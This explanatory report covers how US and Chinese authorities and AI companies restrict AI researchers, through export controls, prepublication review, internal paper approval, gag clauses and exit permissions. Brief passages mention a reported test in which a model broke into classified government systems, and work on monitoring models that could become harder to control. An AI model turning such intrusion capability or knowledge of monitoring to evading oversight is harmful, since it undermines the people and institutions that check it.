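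In late June, OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 to selected customers at the government's request. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* quotes a staff memo in which chief executive Sam Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Hashim thought some such licensing regime was inevitable and better than no government action, but complained that this one had no defined standards.

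In October Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official who sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, went further than Kessler. He vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, to check the behaviour of AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) quotes his reason: "You can't give models the control over humans". That aim has little to do with foreign military intelligence. If BIS issued a letter because a company had been uncooperative, it would still have to cite a foreign risk.

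Under a published rule, companies would at least know which restrictions applied to them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the capabilities that worry it and list them under one of its temporary control codes, so that every developer faced the same threshold. BIS's November rule on remote access to advanced chips applies generally, but it doesn't cover foreign employees who use a model at work.

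### Foreign employees and vetting

Before June, some officials suggested barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models altogether, according to a report in The Information described in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. This would have been a permanent version of the restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff. Companies objected, and the June executive order did not include it.

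Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted deemed exports from its controls on emerging technologies because it worried about the effect on business in the United States. Rozenshtein objects that cutting off foreign staff may remove the researchers a company needs to fix the fault that alarmed the government.

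The Trump administration has also offered to help companies keep such people. A week before the Anthropic letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies on securing their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting".

Government vetting could help companies because state law makes some checks awkward. Most of the leading laboratories are in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to produce an investigative report on someone must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a job candidate. If the government did the checking,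 it could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation on access. But a researcher might then lose her access because of a file she can't read or respond to.

### How a technology control plan grades access

Chip makers, defence contractors and universities already manage foreign staff through technology control plans. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The Just Security article proposes that AI companies adopt the same template, with checks that get stricter as an employee's access becomes more dangerous.

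| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, as for most staff | Immigration status, and a search for the name on government lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A review of travel, business ties and continuing contacts with countries of concern |
| Raw model weights, or the means to switch off a model's safeguards | Closer scrutiny still; for the most sensitive roles, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting on the lines of a security clearance |

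The plan has to differ from a chip maker's in one respect. A chip maker can log who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. The article therefore recommends that companies record staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Those records would help a company detect violations and report them to the government. They would also show an outside investigator how a model had behaved, if the company shared them.

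The article assumes that most employees would need only the lightest check, which may be optimistic. It places anyone who queries an unreleased model in the middle row, and Anthropic, for one, opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. A company that kept doing this would have to review the foreign contacts of much of its workforce or let fewer people use its unreleased models.

### Licences, and the position of Chinese nationals

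Even if a company has vetted a foreign employee, it must apply to BIS for a deemed-export licence if her job involves technology that the EAR controls for her country. Each application covers one person and includes her résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that she will pass the technology on. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan. Until they decide, the company must keep her away from the controlled technology.

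Licence exceptions cover many nationals of partner countries but not Chinese nationals, who make up the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. A company that wants a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa to work with listed technology has to apply for a licence and wait.

The rules on military technology are stricter. Under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. An AI company cannot always tell beforehand whether a model's answer to a Chinese employee will contain civilian technology, for which BIS might grant a licence, or military technical data, for which the State Department would refuse one. In those cases, the company finds out only after the employee has read the answer.

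The Just Security article concludes that companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as some tests for chemical and biological risks, while letting them use models for other purposes. This restriction is much narrower than the ban officials had floated, but it particularly affects safety testing. For example, a Chinese biologist on a work visa would be barred from reading a model's instructions for growing a pathogen, even if she were the employee best able to judge whether they would work.

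## Government review before publication

In some cases, US officials can require a researcher to let them read a paper before she publishes it. This power may come from an agreement she has signed, a statute that makes certain information secret as soon as someone creates it, or export rules that require a licence to publish. Most people at AI companies have probably not signed such an agreement with the government, and the statute and export rules cover only small parts of their work.

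### The usual rule against prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban that stops speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. US courts rarely allow one. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, a federal judge in Wisconsin explained that such a ban faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity".

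In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said a government might block publication in exceptional cases, for example to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. But it later refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam. Two of the justices in that case considered whether publication would cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

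To stop an AI company from publishing its training recipe, the government would have to persuade a judge that publication would do roughly that kind of harm. Showing that Chinese developers would save money by reading the recipe probably wouldn't be enough.

### How a signature changes the rule

Anyone who wants access to classified information has to pass a background investigation, need the information for her work, and sign Standard Form 312, the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2013). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, prescribes the form. The signer promises not to give classified information to an unauthorised person, and this duty lasts for life unless the government releases her in writing. She assigns to the government any money she makes from an improper disclosure, and accepts that it may ask a court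 to stop her from disclosing classified information.

Form 312 doesn't require a researcher to submit her writing for review. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, said so in an older guide, the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, though it encouraged people with doubts to ask for a voluntary review. That duty comes from other documents, such as Form 4414. People who need access to especially sensitive intelligence sign this form, promising to submit relevant writing for review before they publish it, even if it is a novel.

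The leading case on these promises is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he agreed to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained nothing classified, but the Court still made Snepp give up his profits. It reasoned that a former agent who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that the CIA, with its wider knowledge, would have recognised as harmful.

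Snepp argued that the agreement was an unlawful prior restraint. The Court rejected this argument in a footnote, calling the agreement "a reasonable means" of protecting a vital interest. It added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without a written promise.

Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the agreement existed to protect classified information, that Snepp had disclosed none, and that no statute, contract term or common-law rule entitled the government to his profits. The majority's best answer was that the CIA could not reassure its foreign sources if each former officer decided alone what was safe to print. That argument depends on the secrets belonging to other people and governments, so it would be weaker for a company's own test results.

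Forty years later, five former employees of national security agencies challenged the whole system in *Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021) and lost. Writing for a federal appeals court, Judge Niemeyer held that by voluntarily signing their agreements, they had waived their First Amendment right to challenge the duty to submit. He judged the rest of their complaint by whether the agencies' rules were reasonable, a test much easier for the government to meet than the one in *Progressive*.

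Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* argues that people who sign still keep their First Amendment rights and that review is still a prior restraint. The five asked the Supreme Court to take their case in November 2021, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines*. The Knight Institute, which represented them with the American Civil Liberties Union, now lists the case as concluded, and the appeals court's ruling stands.

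According to the majority in *Snepp*, if a signer submits her text and can't agree with the agency on changes, the agency has to go to court for an injunction to block publication.

### From submission to penalty

Niemeyer compared the rules of the four agencies in the *Edgar* case as they stood in 2021.

| Agency | What authors must submit | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence subjects on which the author had classified access | Usually within 30 days, longer for long or complex texts |
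| Department of Defense | Official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department | Authors should send articles at least 10 working days before publication, and books at least 30 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Anything the author isn't sure is unclassified and approved for release | A goal of 25 days |
| ODNI | Anything that discusses ODNI, the intelligence agencies or national security | Within 30 days, if resources allow |

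The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set common rules for all the intelligence agencies in July 2024, in Intelligence Community Directive 711, and later narrowed them in *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711*. The directive covers anyone who has handled classified intelligence under an intelligence agency's sponsorship, including people who work in industry. They have to submit scholarly papers, talks, interviews, social media posts and even résumés for review if an informed intelligence professional might reasonably think the material contains or draws on classified intelligence.

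A researcher has to submit such a paper for review before she shows it to anyone without access, including co-authors, peer reviewers and her own lawyer. Export law is less strict about manuscripts she intends to publish.

The agency may consult other agencies, and it aims to finish its review within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book. It must then send a single written reply that marks which passages she may publish, which she must change and which she must leave out. She has 60 business days to appeal to a different official, who aims to decide within another 30 business days. If the agency approves her text, it can't later discipline her for publishing it.

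Agencies' stated review times are targets, and reviews have often been slow. Thousands of internal documents that the Knight Institute obtained through freedom-of-information lawsuits show that the CIA's review board took 13 days on average in 1982. The board's workload rose from about 1,000 pages a year in the 1970s to more than 150,000 in 2014, and the agency's inspector general projected in a draft report that reviewing a newly submitted book would take over a year.

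The plaintiffs in *Edgar* described waits of three to eleven months for their books. Richard Immerman, a historian of the CIA, waited six months, appealed, and was eventually able to publish roughly 80 per cent of what the reviewers had first cut. Timothy Edgar didn't contest his cuts, to avoid delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers. The court dismissed the case before trial, so it never tested these accounts, and all of them predate the 2024 rules. Still, the two men's experiences suggest that reviewers cut much more than they need to and that many authors accept the cuts.

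Delays like these would matter more in AI research than in the history of intelligence. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If a paper describing a new danger spends six months in review, anyone might be able to download a model that poses that danger before the paper comes out.

The penalties for publishing classified information include loss of clearance, forfeiture of earnings and prosecution. ISOO notes that the government can't dismiss a contractor's employee, but it can bar her from classified projects and cancel her employer's contract or sue under it. An AI company with large defence contracts would therefore have good reason to be stricter with its staff than the agencies are.

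### Information that is secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain nuclear information secret automatically, whereas most classified information becomes secret because an official decides that it should. The Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition does not require that the government produced the data or marked it secret, so on its wording, a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would have created restricted data.

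The government relied on this statute in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The defendants argued that everything in it came from public sources. Judge Warren read the scientists' affidavits and disagreed. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in the manuscript. Warren also thought an author can add something by recognising which public facts matter and putting them together.

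He accepted that the article was not a manual. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since it takes large industry and many skilled scientists. But he worried that the article could help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner by clearing up basic errors. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction, a mistake that no one noticed for about a year.

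Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Wrongly silencing the magazine, he reasoned, would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He granted the injunction because of this "disparity of risk".

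According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the government gave up its case after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine ran the article that November. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional. As a precedent for suppressing technical work, *Progressive* is therefore only a preliminary decision that one trial judge made with obvious reluctance.

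### Export licences for publication

Export law is a weaker basis for review because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover most published information. There are exceptions, such as certain encryption software, and someone who wants to post it online may need a licence first, even if she has signed no agreement. Publishing a training recipe does not require an export licence.

Commerce could try to add AI methods to the exceptions. It would then be licensing publication by people who had never agreed to review, so the presumption against prior restraint should apply fully, at least to a paper that explains a method in words. It is less certain that the presumption applies fully to code and model weights. The government could argue that a file a computer can run is closer to a tool than to speech, and this argument has some appeal for weights, which nobody can read.

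Export law can also affect a paper indirectly. When researchers have to submit a manuscript to the Defense Department, reviewers check it for export-controlled information as well as classified information.

The fundamental research exclusion reflects the policy in NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, that the government should classify fundamental research it needs to control and leave the rest unrestricted. The policy covers only government-funded research, so an AI company that funds its own work can't rely on it.

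### Which AI research the government can review

It is unclear how many researchers at AI companies hold clearances. Those who do most likely need them for defence and intelligence contracts, or for tests that use classified information. If an intelligence agency sponsored a researcher's access, Directive 711 applies to her as it does to a former spy. The directive covers only writing that might contain or draw on classified intelligence, so she can publish a paper on an unrelated topic, such as making chips use less power, without submitting it for review.

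Tests of hacking ability are a harder case. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The article does not describe the test method. If the quotation is accurate, the test records would describe weaknesses in government systems, information that officials can plainly classify. A cleared Anthropic employee who had seen the records could repeat an official public statement about the result, but she would have to submit for review anything she wanted to add about how the model got in.

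A researcher who has seen secret test results might also have to be careful with her company's own results. If Anthropic ran a similar test on civilian systems and found the same weakness, its staff could ordinarily publish that. But in *Edgar*, Judge Niemeyer accepted that when people with official knowledge repeat something already public, they can confirm a secret by lending it credibility. A cautious employee who had seen both sets of results would submit her paper for review or leave the passage out, so the review requirement may restrict the people who know most about a dangerous capability more than anyone else.

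Colleagues without clearances have no duty to submit papers for review, because that duty arises from access to classified information and the agreements that go with it. A company can't create classified information simply by testing its own model. One criminal statute reprinted in ISOO's guide defines classified information as information "originated, owned, or possessed by the United States Government", which doesn't describe a benchmark score on a private server. In June the White House offered AI companies help with vetting their staff, but passing a government check doesn't oblige anyone to submit papers.

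No general statute appears to make AI results secret from the moment they are created. Restricted data is a partial exception, because the definition covers "all data" about the design of atomic weapons, regardless of who or what produced it. If a model in one of the companies' weapons tests produced a workable bomb design that the government hadn't declassified, the transcript could be restricted data immediately, whether or not anyone present had a clearance. Showing it to an outside evaluator could then be a crime. A company would be wise to arrange such tests with the Department of Energy beforehand.

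### Proposals for more government access

The main proposals of 2026 would have companies tell the government more, not have the government review their researchers' publications. One came from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft who signed in a personal capacity. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they asked for auditors inside the leading companies and mandatory reports on how much AI research the companies have automated, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. They also proposed secure, isolated environments for research.

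Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise want the government and the public to see more of how companies automate AI research. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China. These aims conflict if a company publishes a figure that helps a Chinese rival, but much less if the company gives the figure to an official in confidence.

Such reporting could bring more AI research under the classification system. Once an agency has a company's figures, it may decide that they reveal a national security weakness and classify the agency's copy or analysis. Auditors with access would then have the lifetime duty of secrecy that comes with Form 312. It isn't clear whether the company could keep publishing its own figures. A law that requires reports to the government should settle this, preferably by stating that a company's own test results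 don't become classified just because it shared them.

### Should Congress make AI methods secret?

Congress could go further and pass an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. The best argument for such a law is that neither contracts nor export law stops an owner from publishing its methods, and clearance agreements bind only the people who sign them. If a company or a university team discovered a cheap way to train a model that could break into hospitals and power stations, the government would have no clear way to stop them from publishing it.

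Warren's reasoning fits this case quite well. A training recipe lets readers skip failed experiments, as the bomb article might have. A court that wrongly blocks a paper can release it later, but nobody can recall a paper once people around the world have downloaded it. A statute would also help the government in court, since Warren called the existence of one the "most vital difference" between his case and the Pentagon Papers.

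But AI methods are much harder to define than bomb designs. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, whereas the techniques used to train the most powerful models also appear in medical software and student projects. If the law covered all data on training advanced models, a graduate student who found an improvement might commit a crime by telling her supervisor. Limiting the law to models above a certain size would help only a little, because researchers often discover methods on small models and later use them on large ones.

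Secrecy would also be hard to maintain because companies in several countries are working on the same problems, and a US statute would do little to stop a researcher in Beijing or Paris from making the same discovery. *The Progressive* was able to print its article after only about eight months.

The most serious objection seems to be about oversight. Warren could block the technical details because he thought the public could debate nuclear weapons without them. But regulators and independent researchers need to know something about AI training methods to judge whether they make a model deceptive or hard to control. If the law made that knowledge secret, only people with security clearances could check the companies' claims, and many of the best-qualified researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get clearance.

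A statute limited to working instructions for weapons, whether written by a person or a model, would avoid most of these problems. It would leave capability levels, records of failures and general training methods open to publication. Publishing those methods could do real harm if one of them proves as dangerous as some fear. The Federation of American Scientists raised the same difficulty with Warren in 1979. It warned that a technology such as genetic engineering might one day produce both means of destruction that no one should publish and policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. It urged the two sides to negotiate over the text rather than fight in court, and Warren offered them a panel of five mediators.

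## Company approval of papers and confidentiality agreements

The constitutional rule against prior restraint limits the government, not private employers. An AI company can stop a researcher from publishing a paper without a court's approval, because she accepted the company's terms of employment when she took the job. For most people at these companies, the employer's rules matter far more than the government's.

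### The employer's tools

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can sue an employee who takes a training recipe to a rival, but not a rival that works out the recipe independently. Publishing the recipe ends the protection, so the company has a legal reason to check every paper before release.

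Employment contracts add confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. Under a confidentiality clause, the employee agrees not to reveal the company's secrets, usually even after she leaves. Under a non-disparagement clause, she agrees not to criticise the company, so a former employee who tells a newspaper that her managers were reckless may break it without revealing any secret.

Companies can also limit who sees a project. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as among the company's most closely guarded secrets. Someone who has never seen a design can't leak it or warn anyone about it. Employees can lose their jobs for breaking such rules, as three OpenAI safety researchers did in autumn 2026, though they dispute the company's account of what they did.

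Internal approval is the most direct control on publication. A researcher submits her draft, reviewers ask for changes, and managers release the paper, delay it under an embargo or refuse it. If they refuse, she can rewrite the paper, drop it or resign. The best-documented examples come from Google.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google already reviewed its researchers' papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In 2020 it added another stage, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that December, asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. Google's internal pages listed dozens of these subjects, including face analysis, self-driving vehicles, the oil industry, China and bias in Google's own services.

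Google reviewed one study of recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a YouTube user sees next, through its approval process. The draft raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed all references to Google products. The published version says that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It does not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

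Reviewers asked for changes to at least two other papers. One toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The other showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and took out a passage on how such repetition might break copyright or European privacy law. A regulator could still work out the legal problem from the published paper, but the recommendation paper gave readers less information because its authors had replaced their concerns with praise.

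The dispute became public when Timnit Gebru, who led a team on AI ethics with Margaret Mitchell, left Google that month. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on how language models could disadvantage marginalised people. Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, complained that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing work under way to reduce them. An academic reviewer might make the same criticism, but would normally ask for an extra paragraph rather than block publication.

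Reuters had better evidence for this story than journalists have had for most later ones. Dave and Dastin drew on interviews, internal web pages and correspondence, and they saw a draft of the recommendation paper that they could compare with the published version. They relied on unnamed people for the changes to the other two papers. Mitchell spoke under her own name and warned of "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment, but Dean had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The review changed what some researchers wrote, but it evidently didn't stop them from studying harm.

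### Products before papers

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that most current language models depend on. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and Google fell behind in a market that its own research had helped create.

Google changed its policy in early 2023 so that researchers would release AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. The article relayed a Washington Post report that relied on people familiar with the meeting where managers announced the change.

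The 2020 review mostly concerned how a paper described Google and its technology. The 2023 policy covered when papers could be published, even those with nothing embarrassing in them. It also made publication depend partly on how fast the product teams worked.

### The 2025 rules at DeepMind

Google merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind in 2023. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged group had made publishing even harder. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

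The scientists described an embargo of up to six months. In *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the Financial Times story, Berkowitz says that the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI and that authors had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that the company would release something like the transformer paper today.

DeepMind also refused some papers outright, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The scientists described one paper that showed Google's Gemini model performing worse than OpenAI's GPT-4 and another that revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT. DeepMind reportedly blocked the second to avoid looking hostile to a competitor.

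DeepMind acknowledged its policy had changed, but said it still published hundreds of papers a year. It argued that the new process helped researchers because they learned early which work they could publish and didn't waste effort. It also said that when its researchers find a security flaw in another company's product, it gives that company time to fix the flaw before publishing.

Several outlets repeated these claims, but all relied on the one Financial Times story. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) gives separate support. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, wrote it when he left DeepMind, a few weeks before that story appeared. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined in 2018, and that he had kept publishing only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say".

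Carlini didn't say which papers had caused trouble, so his account doesn't confirm the two refusals. It does suggest that the number of published papers is a poor measure of how strict a company is. His output looked normal from outside, and a less stubborn or less well-known researcher might have given up.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. That may be too pessimistic if the embargo was aimed at generative AI, where Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

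### OpenAI's economic research

A similar dispute at OpenAI concerned AI's effect on the economy. In late 2025 WIRED reported, citing four sources, that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on economic harm. According to Landymore's summary of the report in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, at least two members of the economic research team had left, partly out of frustration over this.

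One of them was Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message to colleagues, in which he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. He wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and that people expected it to take responsibility for the results.

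Kwon's memo can be read in two ways. He said explicitly that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, and a company that creates a problem probably should help solve it. But a researcher who has found that AI is destroying jobs may have no solution to offer, and if she needs one before she can publish, the finding could be delayed for a long time.

The accounts of this dispute don't identify a particular paper that OpenAI refused. They are better evidence that staff felt pressure over what to study than that managers suppressed a finding. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, had made a milder complaint under his own name. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he said he wanted "more freedom to publish", but still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

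### What companies publish in 2026

Anthropic's practice seems to depend on the type of research. Carlini, who left DeepMind to join the company, spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic before he started. He understood from them that it treats safety as research and publishes it, but keeps its work on training the best models and designing products private. He said that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances.

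Anthropic's later actions fit this description. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model's abilities and failures but leaves out the training recipe. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave staff from the evaluator METR access much like an employee's, but The Wall Street Journal reports that the company told its employees not to share "model architectures" with them because of the risk of leaks.

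OpenAI also publishes safety research. In October its research leaders cited the company's papers on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and tests it had released for others to use. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints their statement.

Companies can't easily publish safety findings while withholding a model's design if the design itself is the safety problem. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned colleagues about possible new architectures that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. A system card that omits the architecture can report that a model passed its monitoring tests, but outside readers cannot tell from it whether the next design will make those tests useless.

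Google's current rules are less clear, because DeepMind's management has changed since the 2025 reports. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August 2026, and some teams were due to move into the main company, according to Reuters' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. He had already been running Gemini's development, and Google was under pressure to catch up with its rivals, so a return to the openness of 2017 seems unlikely.

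### Competition, misuse or reputation

A company might refuse to approve a paper because it would help a competitor, help someone do harm, or embarrass the company. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what the company would let the author publish instead. If the company is worried about competition, the author should be able to publish her test results without the methods, or publish everything once the methods are no longer new. If it is worried about misuse, she should be able to publish after removing the dangerous details or waiting for a fix. If it is worried about embarrassment, these changes won't help, because it objects to the paper's conclusion.

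| Reported restriction | Motive that fits best | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's changes to the recommendation paper, 2020 | Reputation | A draft and internal correspondence |
| Google's change to the translation paper, 2020 | Reputation | An unnamed source |
| Google's removal of legal risks from the paper on memorised text, 2020 | Reputation, or fear of lawsuits | An unnamed source; correspondence shows only that the review was long |
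| Google's product-first policy, 2023 | Competition | Unnamed sources |
| DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers, 2025 | Competition | Unnamed scientists; Carlini supports the general claim |
| DeepMind's refusal of the Gemini comparison, 2025 | Reputation | Unnamed scientists |
| DeepMind's refusal of the paper on ChatGPT's flaws, 2025 | Relations with a competitor, possibly misuse | Unnamed scientists |
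| OpenAI's caution on economic harm, 2025 | Reputation | Unnamed sources, a farewell message and a memo |

The Gemini comparison is the clearest case among the refusals. A finding that one model does worse than another doesn't show a competitor how to build a better one, and outsiders could run much the same test on the public versions. A six-month embargo would have served Google almost as well, since both companies might have had newer models by then and few people would have cared about the result.

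Concern about misuse could justify delaying the paper on ChatGPT's flaws until OpenAI had fixed them, because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. DeepMind says its policy requires such a delay. But the scientists gave a different reason, which is the better explanation if DeepMind never released the paper.

Companies cite misuse as a general reason for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that if AI was going to become "unbelievably potent", making it open source didn't make sense. His argument is strongest for model weights and methods, and much weaker for a study of jobs or a comparison between two chatbots.

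The press reports probably make misuse look more common than it is, because a researcher who thinks managers buried an awkward result has more reason to call a journalist than one who agrees that her paper is dangerous. Most of the sources are also anonymous, so readers can't check whether a paper had other faults. Still, documents about the 2020 recommendation paper show that at least one company pressed authors to change a paper for reasons unrelated to protecting a capability lead.

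### Agreements that continue after the job ends

Researchers who resign may still be unable to speak freely about their former employer. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which might be worth millions of dollars.

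Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, left without signing the agreement. He said publicly that he had given up a very large sum to do so. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Both statements could be true if he left expecting to lose shares that the company later said he could keep. The threat of losing equity would still have pressured anyone who believed it to sign.

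Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the provision existed but said he hadn't known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that documents signed by him and other executives, and leaked to Vox, suggested otherwise. On 23 May 2024 the company told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity. It released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for "mutual" agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Mutual agreements are probably most common among senior people who negotiated their own exits and may know the most.

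Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had granted it.

Google DeepMind also had a lifetime clause. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from ever criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also resigned, posted the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. Current staff in Britain then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

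Non-disparagement clauses do little to protect a company's lead in AI capabilities, because the confidentiality clause already forbids former employees to reveal methods, test results or anything else the company keeps secret. They add only a ban on criticism, even criticism based only on public facts. British law overrides such a clause where it would block certain disclosures in the public interest, but one DeepMind employee pointed out that an unenforceable ban can still intimidate people.

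On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google has since dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires. It hasn't amended existing contracts, so researchers who signed one have to rely on the executive's statement when deciding whether to speak.

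## China's exit permissions and technology export list

In China, some AI researchers need the state's approval before they leave the country, even if they work for a private company, whereas US export law doesn't stop researchers from travelling abroad with knowledge of their company's methods. The Chinese government has also proposed adding the most advanced AI models to its list of technologies that need an export licence. Since September 2026, Chinese officials have been able to bar citizens who break the export rules from leaving the country.

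### Who needs permission to leave

The lists of restricted people are secret. Outsiders know about them only from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg in May and September 2026. Many other outlets have covered the restrictions, but they mostly repeat Bloomberg's two reports.

The first report, which ran in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, outlines how the system works. Once officials tell a person that she is restricted, she needs approval from the "relevant authorities" before travelling abroad. Officials choose people based on how important they consider them to the country, regardless of rank or employer. A young engineer who knows how to train a leading model could therefore be restricted when her department head is not. By May, officials had notified people including startup founders, researchers and executives. Alibaba and DeepSeek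 were among the companies affected.

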